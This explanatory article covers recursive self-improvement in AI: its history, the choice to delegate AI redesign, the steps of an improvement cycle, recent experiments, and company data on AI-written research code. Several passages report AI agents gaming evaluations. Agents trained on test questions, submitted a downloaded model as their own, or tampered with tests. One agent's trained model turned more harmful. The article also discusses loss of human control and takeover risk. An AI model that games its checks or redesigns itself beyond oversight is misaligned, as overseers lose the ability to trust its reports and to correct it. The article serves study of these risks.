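# Letting an AI system redesign itself: recursive self-improvement as a decision and a danger

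## What it means to let an AI system redesign itself

In recursive self-improvement (RSI), an AI system builds a better AI system, or turns itself into one, and the better system then does the same. Researchers have written about the possibility since the 1960s. By 2026 several of the largest AI companies were treating it as a practical matter, and some had made it a goal. Much of the worry is about one version, in which people start the process and make no further decisions while it runs.

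Imagine a company with an AI system about as good at AI research as its best staff. Until now the staff have decided what to try, and the system has helped them try it. The company could instead give the system access to the company's computers and tell it to improve its own design. The system would look for improvements, test them and produce a stronger system. The stronger system would take over the work and produce its own replacement, and this would continue for as long as the gains kept coming, with no further decisions by the staff.

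People often picture that decision as pushing a button. Jack Clark, who heads an institute at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described something close to that in an interview with Axios for *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He thought it more likely than not that by the end of 2028 somebody could tell an AI system "Make a better version of yourself" and the system would do so entirely on its own.

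### The basic terms

A *model* is the trained core of an AI system: a large mathematical function that takes in text, images or other data and computes an output. Its *architecture* is the design of that function, including its parts and how they connect. Engineers choose the architecture, but an automatic process called *training* finds the *weights*, the enormous set of numbers that fill in the design and determine what the model does. Typically, the model predicts the next word of a text, and a program measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. This is repeated an enormous number of times. Two models with the same architecture but different weights can behave differently.

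A model by itself only computes outputs. The *harness* is the ordinary software around it that supplies tools, memory and instructions, so that an output can run a program or edit a file. *Compute* is the processing power used to train and run AI systems and to test research ideas. Compute is limited, so even a very fast AI researcher would have to wait for its experiments to finish.

A *successor* is the next AI system in the chain. It may be a modified copy of the old system or a new one trained from scratch, so the "self" in "self-improvement" isn't strictly literal. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord counts both as recursive self-improvement in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

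*Superintelligence* means an AI system far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. A system is *misaligned* if it pursues goals, or acts in ways, that its developers did not intend. This can happen without malice. For example, a system rewarded in training for making software tests pass may learn to tamper with the tests. *Alignment* is the work of preventing such failures.

### Good's machine and Yudkowsky's seed

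The argument for taking the scenario seriously goes back to the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Researchers now use that phrase for AI compressing years of AI progress into months or less.

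Good favoured building the machine. The article opens by stating that "the survival of man depends on" building one early. Good wrote that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". According to a Gizmodo article on Good, discussions of artificial intelligence rarely leave out this argument. But they sometimes omit the condition. Ord, for example, stops quoting the passage before that point. The condition is demanding because people would be relying on the machine to explain how to control it, which helps only if the explanation is honest and they can tell that it is.

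Good's reasoning also has a gap. A machine's ability to design a better machine does not by itself produce an explosion. If every improvement were smaller than the last and harder to find, the process would fizzle out. Good does not explain in the passage why this would not happen, and, as Ord notes, he only implies that the design step repeats.

In *Re: AI*, a message to an online mailing list, Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999) claimed to have invented the term "seed AI" and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture. The seed AI redesigns itself to be more intelligent, then uses the added intelligence to redesign itself again. It continues until it reaches the limits of the available hardware or becomes clever enough to create nanotechnology and use it to build new physical infrastructure.

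In that message Yudkowsky said he was not worried about such a system becoming humanity's enemy. His tone had changed by June 2001. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) took as its default scenario a single seed AI that becomes superintelligent very quickly and has, at least potentially, almost absolute physical power over the world. In his view, making it friendly could bring arbitrarily large benefits, and failing to do so could cause arbitrarily great harm. Ord credits the term "recursive self-improvement" to Yudkowsky's work of the same year.

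The seed AI was conceived as a program that could read its own code. Today's models don't fit that description, because their behavior depends mostly on weights that nobody wrote and that neither people nor AI systems can read the way a programmer reads source code. For such a system, redesigning itself would largely mean changing the training method, running it, and testing the result, as its developers do now.

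### The argument in steps

The modern argument assumes less than Good's did. It holds that a system able to do AI research can start the process, even if it doesn't outperform everyone at everything. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. An AI system can design AI systems at least as well as the people who do so now.
2. People tell it to improve its own design, and allow it to make the changes.
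3. Each gain makes the next gain easier to achieve.
4. People cannot follow or check the changes at the speed at which they arrive.
5. Therefore one decision, taken at the start, may settle outcomes that nobody chose.

Whether AI systems can match human AI designers and whether gains compound are empirical questions, and whether people can keep up with the changes is mostly empirical too. But the step in which people instruct and permit the system to redesign itself is a choice. Someone could accept everything else in the list and still conclude that people should never give the instruction.

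People close to the work expect AI systems to become very capable at AI research soon. *An Alien Mind*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026), draws on the company's internal results and reports a "strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. Outsiders cannot check these results, though Pachocki offered them as grounds for "extreme caution" rather than as a boast.

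Even careful forecasters disagree about how likely an intelligence explosion is. In November 2026, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel recorded a conversation between Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil gave around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI systems more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, while Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027. Both agreed that the gap between their probabilities was not huge, and that either number was high enough to require a plan. That seems right, because even the lower estimate is a one-in-five chance of a very large change within about two years.

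Sceptics tend to object most to the premise that gains make further gains easier. Critics such as the AI researcher François Chollet argue that diminishing returns, or other basic constraints, would prevent any rapid escape from human understanding and control. The definition of RSI allows for this, and whether the critics are right depends on quantities that people can try to measure.

The premise about checking depends partly on how fast an AI system can produce changes, which is a matter of fact, and partly on whether a company chooses to hold the process to a speed its staff can follow. A company that did so would lose time while its rivals moved ahead. In a 2025 interview, one professor expected that once AI systems could run whole research cycles, people would become the bottleneck and companies would "try to remove the humans, by all means".

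The conclusion uses "may" because unchecked changes do harm only if something in them is wrong. If the first system were reliably aligned and kept its successors aligned, people might lose track of the details and still be glad of the result. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Clark, leaves both possibilities open. AI systems might find solutions to alignment that people have missed, or might be wise enough to stop if they could not. But the occasional misalignment of present models might also compound as models build their successors, until people lose control.

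Many AI safety experts fear the second outcome because, as Fortune (2026) reports, it is unclear whether progress on alignment would keep up with the acceleration in everything else. Ord adds that even if no AI system had bad goals, larger jumps in capability between releases would deprive society of the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. Good's proviso about docility was meant to address the same problem, and nobody has yet shown how to satisfy it.

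For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. The researchers came from universities and from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more doubtful than company researchers about explosive growth.

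The figure of 20 out of 25 probably overstates concern across the field. The interviewers approached 182 people, most of whom did not take part. They found participants through papers and workshops on related subjects and through personal recommendations, including requests for people who "might have thought deeply about this". The study is better evidence of how informed people reason about the question than of how many researchers hold each view.

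### Kaplan's "ultimate risk"

The most prominent statement that the choice itself is the danger came from Jared Kaplan, a physicist who is co-founder and chief scientist of Anthropic, a company that may have to make that choice. In a December 2025 interview with the Guardian, Kaplan said that humanity would have to decide before 2030 whether to take the "ultimate risk" of letting AI systems train themselves to become more powerful, and called this "the biggest decision", according to TelecomLive's *Anthropic co-founder warns AI may design its own successor*. A later report, Mondo's *AI više ne treniraju ljudi*, which draws on Business Insider, gives Kaplan's window as 2027 to 2030.

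Futurism's *Risky Business* describes Kaplan as optimistic about keeping AI systems aligned with human interests. But Kaplan worried about powerful AI systems training other AI systems, calling this "an extremely high-stakes decision" because "once no one's involved in the process, you don't really know". This raised two questions, whether people lose control of the process and whether they even know what the AI systems are doing.

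These are different failures. A company might understand what its systems were doing but be unable to stop them, or it might be able to switch them off but not know that it should. The second failure is easy to overlook because a company with a working off switch appears to be in control.

Kaplan's view carries some weight because he knows the technology and his employer profits from advancing it. It is still a judgement, and the date range he gave in an interview is not a methodical forecast. The word "decision" also implies a recognisable moment of choice, but companies may hand the work over so gradually that no such moment stands out.

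### Three things people call RSI

AI self-redesign is hard to discuss partly because people use the same words for very different arrangements. In March 2026 Elon Musk said of xAI's Grok models that "every successive model is built by the one before it". In June, as Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reported, Anthropic's essay raised the possibility that each new Claude could be built by the version before it, "without human involvement". Musk was describing current practice, which he clarified was not yet fully automated, whereas the essay was describing something that had not happened.

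In its loosest sense, RSI covers any help that AI gives to AI research. People choose the questions and do much of the work, and they use existing models to write code for the next ones. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (Los Angeles Times) that this had been going on for years. Ord uses the term broadly, including cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where the gains quickly run out. RSI in this sense has already begun, but we learn little about the danger from knowing that.

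In a stronger arrangement, AI systems do most of the research and people direct it. OpenAI was moving towards this in September 2026. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set the research priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

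Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, propose keeping people involved by building AI systems specifically to be good at doing research with them, from the first idea to the experiment. They think this "co-improvement" is safer and easier to achieve than self-improvement.

In *full delegation*, the arrangement in the opening scenario, people set the goal of improvement, and AI systems choose, make and test the changes over several generations with no human decision in between. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, describes this sort of process as autonomous RSI, in which an AI designs the next version of itself, then the next, and so on. Aguirre called pursuing it "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity".

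Of the 25 participants in Field and colleagues' interviews, 17 expected AI research to pass through these arrangements gradually and in order, from systems that speed up programming to systems that work more and more independently. But a company that is able to delegate everything may choose not to, and definitions of RSI can blur the difference between the ability and the choice. Anthropic reserves the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. That definition covers a single generation, so a company with such a system could still examine each successor and decide whether to let it begin on the next. Even in the future that Anthropic describes as full recursive self-improvement, people still work on oversight and verification.

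OpenAI makes a similar distinction between having the ability and using it. It wants an automated AI researcher working under human supervision by March 2028, and hopes such a system could also do alignment research. But it writes that rapid RSI is not necessarily an outcome to pursue, and that it does not yet know how to get safely to "aligned, full RSI".

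## What happens in one cycle of self-improvement

A cycle of self-improvement is mostly ordinary research. The researcher, human or AI, finds a weakness in an AI system, thinks of a change, writes the code, tests it on a small scale, applies it at full scale, checks whether it helped, and puts the improved system to work on the next cycle.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) includes a log of an AI system doing nearly all of this by itself on a small scale. The experiment concerns *post-training*. A large model first goes through *pretraining*, in which it learns to continue text from an enormous collection. This produces a *base model*, and post-training is the shorter round of training that turns it into a useful assistant.

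The researchers gave each AI *agent* (a model run with software that lets it work through long tasks on its own) a small base model, internet access and ten hours on one graphics processor. The agent had to raise the base model's score on one *benchmark*, or standard test. In the published example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 tried to make Google's Gemma-3-4B better at writing short Python functions.

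### The steps of a cycle

A cycle starts with a diagnosis of the current system, based on its test results. Claude ran the base model on 20 test problems, and the model solved none. Scores like this are easy to misread, because a model can fail for lack of knowledge or because it writes its answers in a form the marking program can't read. *EvoMaster* (2026) describes an agent whose first trained model scored zero on a set of graduate-level science questions. The agent changed the answer format used in training, and a later version scored 30%, where guessing would give about 25%. A wrong diagnosis can also end a cycle too early. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) points out that a flat score may mean the model has reached its limit, or only that the test is no longer informative.

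The next step is to propose a change based on the diagnosis, published research and notes on earlier attempts. Claude searched the web for a public collection of programming exercises and decided to train on it. Plausible proposals can still be wrong, and testing the wrong ones uses up compute, so much of a researcher's skill lies in choosing which to test.

Implementation turns the proposal into working code. Claude wrote a training program with a filter that threw out exercises resembling the test problems. Besides the obvious danger of bugs, a subtler one is that the code runs without errors but does something slightly different from what was proposed, so the later test measures the wrong idea.

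A small trial should come next, running the new code on a sample of the data to get an early estimate of whether the idea works while using little compute. Claude instead went straight to training on about 203,000 exercises, and the run timed out after nearly six hours with 38% of the work done. Claude then cut the number of exercises to 20,000. Small trials can also mislead, since a gain on a small model or in a short run may disappear with a larger model or a longer run.

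Full training uses the chosen recipe with much more compute to produce a candidate system. For a leading model, this is the most expensive step, and it can cause unintended changes in behavior that nobody is measuring. Claude's shorter run finished without trouble.

The evaluation step runs the candidate through a set of tests to determine whether to keep or discard it. After Claude supplied a missing file, its model solved 28.7% of 150 test problems, and another round of training raised that to 37.3%. The whole run took nine hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in Claude usage fees. The main risk at this step is that the score rises for the wrong reason. In other runs, Rank and colleagues caught agents training on the test questions, or downloading a finished assistant model and submitting it as their own.

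Finally, the accepted system goes to work on the next cycle. Claude's run stopped before this step. It had improved a different and much weaker model, which could not take over as the researcher, and Claude itself was no better at research than before. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) sets out the evidence this step would need. The successor has to inherit the change and use it. To show that the system has become better at improving AI, researchers need more than a higher test score. They must also compare the new improvement method with the old one under the same conditions, to rule out extra compute or a better starting point as the cause of the difference.

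### Accepting a change by proof or by test

Much depends on the rule for keeping a change, because later cycles build on whatever it lets through. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *Gödel machine*, a program with an extremely strict rule. As *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) summarises it, the machine rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite increases its *expected utility*. This is the average value of the possible outcomes, judged by the machine's goal and weighted by how probable each outcome is. If *p* is the present program and *p′* is the rewritten one, the machine needs a proof that

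E[U | *p′*] > E[U | *p*]

and until it finds one, it leaves its code alone.

A valid proof is attractive because, unlike a good test result, it cannot be due to luck. But the proof covers only what the designers wrote down. If the formal goal left out something people cared about, the machine could correctly prove that a harmful rewrite was an improvement.

The standard also can't be met for present AI systems. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to an agent that writes software. A tool that works well in one setup may confuse the agent in another, depending on how its model was trained. Proving that the tool would help would require a precise mathematical account of how billions of weights respond to it. Nobody has such an account, and a better theorem prover would not provide one.

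Their Darwin Gödel Machine tests changes instead. It begins with one simple coding agent that can run commands and edit files. In each round, the program picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The chosen agent reads the logs of its own test attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new agent then attempts benchmark problems. It enters the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

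Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real faults in public software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents made changes that a competent engineer might make. For example, they gave themselves a more precise editing tool, and they began making several attempts at a problem and using a model to pick the best.

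Zhang and colleagues also ran two comparisons. In one, the original agent made all the changes, however good the later agents became. Scores improved at first, but the gains soon tapered off. This slowdown is the study's best evidence that the improved agents were better at improving agents. In the other comparison, the program kept no archive and always built on the latest working version, so one bad change made later improvements harder. The archive helped because good designs sometimes came from poor ones, and the line leading to the best agent included two dips in performance.

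At least part of the agents' improvement was general, rather than an adaptation to the test used to select them. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score, although the program had never used Polyglot to select it.

Later systems extend the design. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), guides its search with a measure based on an agent's whole line of descendants. Another system, Hyperagents, can also edit the part that proposes the edits. It is less clear whether such additions help. According to *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026), the developers of AIDE² reported a series of better research agents whose gains carried over to new tasks, but had not decisively shown that their improver beat a strong conventional alternative.

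When tests replace proof, it also matters who controls the tests. In *Who Improves the Robot?*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) allow a self-improving system to change how it checks its own updates. But they argue that it must not be the only judge of that change, because it could learn to satisfy its own standard without improving. They therefore require a separate evaluator whose tasks and scoring rules the system cannot read, train on or modify. The Darwin Gödel Machine partly had this protection, since its agents could not change the rules for managing the archive and choosing parents.

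### What a cycle can change

The Darwin Gödel Machine changed only its harness, and the model inside stayed the same from the first round to the last. That made for quick cycles. A run of 80 rounds, two at a time, took about two weeks, or roughly eight hours per round. Other parts of an AI system take longer to change. From quickest to slowest, the main options are:

1. The harness. An agent can rewrite tools, memory and instructions in minutes, and most of the time goes on testing the result.
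2. Post-training. This adjusts the weights of an existing model and can take hours or days, though developers spend longer on their leading models.
3. Training code and data. Better code makes training cheaper and better data makes it more effective, but the benefit arrives only with the next training run.
4. Architecture and pretraining. Training a large new model usually takes weeks or months.
5. Chips. Engineers have to design, manufacture and install a new chip before any model can use it, which usually takes years.

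A system that can change only its harness is soon limited by its model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, and their results illustrate it. They put three models into the simple starting harness, and all three scored between 19% and 23% on SWE-bench. In the improved harness, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 33%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 50% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 59.5%. The starting harness had held all three back, and the choice of model mattered much more in the improved one. A harness can give a model better tools and more attempts, but it can't select a good idea if none of the attempts contains one.

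*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) argues that growing compute use will stop such a loop even earlier. Additional instructions and repeated attempts use compute every time the system runs, so a loop that improves only the harness makes each run steadily more compute-intensive. Training can build the same skill into the weights, with a different pattern of compute use. The paper calls this a law, which is premature, but it does specify that a loop would refute it by continuing to improve a single layer without increasing the compute needed for each run.

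Some researchers want one loop to cover several layers. *Recursa* (November 2026) describes a system intended to improve its model, its harness and its store of knowledge. So far the system improves only the store, which holds instructions, skills and memory, and the paper calls the other two "ongoing work".

Progress on training data depends on where the data come from. In December 2025, Weston and Foerster described training on text written by AI systems as a standard part of building leading models. Getting data from other sources still requires people. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* gives the example of negotiating for a collection of undigitised scientific papers, which AI may not be able to do for some time.

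AI systems have also begun to contribute to the algorithms inside leading models. According to *Beyond Superintelligence*, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve designs algorithms that go back into the company's Gemini models. This is closer to self-improvement than a better harness is, because it improves the model itself.

Changing the architecture is different again, because a model's weights work only in the design they were trained in. If an agent adds layers to a model or changes how information passes between them, the old weights no longer fit. Engineers can sometimes reuse some of them when the change is small, but a substantial redesign generally means training a new model from scratch. An AI system told to improve its own architecture would therefore try a new design on small models and then train a large one, while the old system continued unchanged.

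At the end of 2025, Weston and Foerster judged AI systems that improve their own architectures to be "still in their infancy". New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking* describes a later attempt, ASI-Evolve from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, as a continuous loop that creates variations of AI models, alters how they are trained and adjusts the data they learn from.

### How well AI systems do the research

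Post-training is the deepest layer at which researchers have tested many AI agents side by side. Rank and colleagues averaged each agent's results over four base models and seven benchmarks, giving harder benchmarks more weight. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the unmodified base models and 51.1% for the developers' own finished versions.

The gain was less impressive than it looks, because the base models reached 18.1% without any training when the researchers put a few worked examples before each question. But each agent had only ten processor-hours, while the developers had used thousands. Agents could also beat the developers when the goal was narrow. One trained a Gemma model to score 89% at calling software tools correctly, compared with 67% for Google's own version, which also had to be good at many other things.

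Newer agents do better. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) reports that on one of the same base models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 36.5%, compared with 44.8% for the developer's finished version. That gap is much smaller than in the March figures, though the result doesn't show how the newer agent would do on the other three base models.

In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) set a task closer to a company's real work. In September and October they gave ten AI agents a base model from Nvidia with about 30 billion weights. Each agent had six days and 1,000 hours of processor time to turn the model into a good general assistant. The agents chose the data, wrote the training code and decided which version to submit.

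All ten produced a working assistant. The best, made by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, closed a median of 76% of the gap between the base model and Nvidia's own assistant across 12 benchmarks. People who compared answers without knowing which model wrote them rated the two assistants equally, after a statistical adjustment for length and formatting. Using more processor time did not reliably produce a better assistant. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 19 processor-hours, and people preferred its assistant to two others that had each taken about 1,000.

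The agents then received people's votes on their models and had three more days to improve them. Eight of the ten models rose relative to Nvidia's in the adjusted ratings, but benchmark scores barely changed. The model with the biggest gain was one whose typical answer had grown from 61 to 508 *tokens*, the word fragments that models process. The adjustment should remove much of the advantage of longer answers, though probably not all.

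A more serious problem appeared on a safety test, where the model trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash scored 2.6 for giving harmful help before the second stage and 24.5 after it. The agent had been told to make the strongest model it could, and its instructions did not mention safety. Nothing in the results suggests that it was trying to make the model more harmful.

An agent can also change its idea of what counts as success. *A-Evolve-Training* (2026) reports four rounds of post-training on another 30-billion-weight Nvidia model, with no person in the loop. The resulting model finished within one point of the best human entry on a single benchmark. The system revised its own rules of evidence in ways its operators would not have prescribed. This may have been good research practice, but Zhou and colleagues want an outside judge for changes of this sort.

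Anthropic has tested its own models on separate parts of the research process. One test covers the loop of writing code, running it and trying again. Claude receives a program that trains a small AI model and has to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

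Anthropic cautions that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so the 52 is not a forecast for real training runs. The rise from 3 to 52 on the same task is more informative, and suggests that models have become far better at this kind of work.

Another project gave agents the open research problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute.

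The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents also had far more working time than the two researchers they were compared with, probably around ten times as much if the researchers kept normal hours. And the result did not transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic deploys. This last limitation matters most for self-improvement, because a loop that produces gains only in small trials would not improve the next full system.

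Anthropic also tested how well its models judge what to try next. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a person had taken an unhelpful direction, and had various Claude models suggest a next step after seeing only the work up to that point. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's or the person's next step was better. It chose the model's step 51% of the time for Anthropic's best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for its best model of April 2026.

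But these moments were chosen because the person had done badly. In a separate set of 127 moments when the person's next move had been strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. So the models could often improve on a researcher's poor decision, but they would also often have replaced a good decision with a worse one. Whether handing over the decisions would help overall depends on how often each situation arises, which the test does not measure.

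Some researchers think the main abilities AI systems still lack are choosing what to improve and judging the results. Der Spiegel (2026) reports that, according to one expert, Yang, a truly self-improving system would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence and would break the task down by itself. Today people are still needed mostly at the start of the cycle, to decide which part of the code an AI system should improve, and at the end, because AI systems are not yet good enough at evaluating their own results.

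### A five-level scale

Research papers also use the language of self-improvement loosely. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and complained that terms such as "self-refine" and "self-play" mix together fundamentally different ambitions.

*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a September 2026 paper by researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions, proposes a five-level scale of AI self-improvement. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* describes the levels. At the lowest, an AI system carries out improvement procedures that engineers have designed. At the next, it chooses how to upgrade itself. Higher up, it works out what new information or experience it needs, and adapts to changes once it is in use. At the top, it keeps refining the methods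 by which AI improves.

The scale counts only improvements that last beyond a single task and pass to successor systems, so a chatbot that corrects one of its answers does not qualify. The researchers give no timetable, but they expect progress to vary by field, with a clearer path in software engineering than in robotics or scientific discovery.

Ranking systems on a single scale can make them look more alike than they are. Zhou and colleagues cite other researchers who warn against collapsing independent dimensions into one scale of autonomy. The Darwin Gödel Machine is hard to place on such a scale. It rewrote the tools it used to make further rewrites, which sounds like the top level, but it worked only on programming, and people had fixed its model, test and selection rule in advance.

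Zhou and colleagues use their own scale to classify robots by whether a change improves the robot's performance or the way it improves and, separately, by whether the gains extend beyond a single task. They reserve the highest level for systems in which an independent evaluator has shown, under controlled conditions, that each update brings a larger gain than the one before. They found no robot system in the literature that had demonstrated recursive self-improvement as they define it.

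## How much AI research AI systems already do

The agents in RSI Arena had a self-contained task, a deadline and a fixed supply of compute. Research inside an AI company is messier, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from the companies' own figures. By December 2026, AI systems were writing most of the new code at several leading companies and finishing many tasks that would take a person hours. People still chose the problems and judged the results, and no company had disclosed a system that could do research without people in those roles.

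### Code written by AI

According to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company *merged*, or accepted into its shared codebase, in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its programming agent Claude Code.

Anthropic counted the merged lines of code that its records could attribute to Claude. It considers the count conservative because the records have gaps and other software, not people, wrote some of the remaining lines. Its leaders have put Claude's share at 90% or more, a figure that includes scripts and experimental code. Neither number measures who made the decisions, since an engineer who tells Claude what to build and then reviews the work may have made all the important ones without writing any code.

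In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026 as the models worked alone for longer.

Anthropic writes that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Some of the new code is also work that would not otherwise have been done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. But Anthropic would not have assigned anyone to it, so the fixes were useful but did not save four years of labour.

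The quality of the code is harder to judge. Many Anthropic staff thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by the middle of 2026, though some disagreed. Automated tests can overstate the quality of code. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined agent-written fixes that had passed the tests on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults. According to the summary in METR's *Notes* of this March 2026 finding, the projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them.

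### Tasks that agents finish alone

OpenAI has published figures on whole research tasks, which are closer to what full delegation would require. Between March and October 2026, the share that its agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

These are estimates made partly by AI. For an earlier version of the analysis, published in September, OpenAI had an AI agent sort researchers' sessions by how long a person would have needed and whether the work succeeded, and excluded sessions with an unclear outcome. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, so if they learned which ones suit the agents and delegated more of those, the success rate would rise even if the agents stayed the same. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan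 casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges this possibility. Growing confidence could also lead researchers to delegate harder work, which would bias the success rate downward.

Agents' success depends heavily on the kind of work. They succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor a training run but only 35% of those to launch one. They succeeded on 72% of technical questions and in 29% of attempts to build the environments where models are trained and tested, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The lowest rate, 25%, was for writing the software that runs finished models. A loop of self-improvement needs all of these steps, so failure at one could stop it even if the average success rate is high.

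Longer tasks also needed more help. In the six months before the September report, people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

A success rate near 50% is useful to a researcher who checks the output, but it would be too low to leave the work unsupervised. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam used the companies' data to estimate the length of task that agents could complete 80% of the time. His estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he raised the number to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests, and nine minutes at Google. Projections from benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times as long.

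Part of that gap comes from how people time the tasks. METR's benchmark uses the hours a generally skilled programmer would need, but an expert who already knows the code might be up to ten times faster. Correcting for the full tenfold difference would still leave the benchmark projections three or four times too long. Naam blames the choice of test problems, because a benchmark needs tasks a program can mark, and these tend to be tidier than real work.

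Agents' low reliability has not stopped researchers from using them. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, up 62% in a month. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth.

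### Where the ideas come from

OpenAI also asked the developers of its recent models who had thought of the main improvements. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the pretraining researchers credited people with every core idea they named, though models had helped implement them. Two months later, for GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's programming agent. One said Codex had supplied key insights. Another had come up with the main idea alone but could not get it to work well until Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

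This evidence is based on recollections, and people may be slow to notice or admit that a tool had the better idea. Still, it fits with what the agents spend their time on. OpenAI sorted the agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research activities, which runs from deciding what to work on, through designing, building and running experiments, to analysing and communicating the results. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text the agents produced. Plans are short, so this measure would understate the agents' part in planning, but it gives no sign that they were setting the direction.

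The researchers' complaints were also about judgement. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists weaknesses in planning experiments and producing reliable results, and notes that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting. Staff at Anthropic described much the same limit. One said people had the ideas while models implemented, tested and evaluated them about ten times faster than before.

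It is unclear whether this division will last. An OpenAI pretraining researcher claimed to be better than the agents at telling which ideas deserved attention, but had no confidence that this would stay true for long. Anthropic argues that this advantage may matter less than people suppose, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and only rarely from a new idea. If so, AI systems could greatly speed up research before they had good judgement, though they would still need somebody to decide which fixes were worth making.

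### Why eight times the code is not eight times the progress

Suppose that a researcher spends half the week writing code and the other half thinking, reading results and waiting for experiments. An agent that makes the coding instant saves half the week, so the researcher can at most double the amount of research done. The general rule is Amdahl's law. If a share *s* of the work becomes *k* times faster and the rest stays as it was, then

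overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

If half the work is done eight times faster, the whole job is done only about 1.8 times faster, because the other half takes as long as before. Anthropic already has this problem, since its engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it.

The law assumes that every piece of research needs a fixed amount of code. If so, a researcher who used to spend half the week coding could at most double their code output, because the rest of their work would limit how much research there was to write code for. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code as before, so either coding used to take up nearly all of their time, or they now write much more code for each unit of progress.

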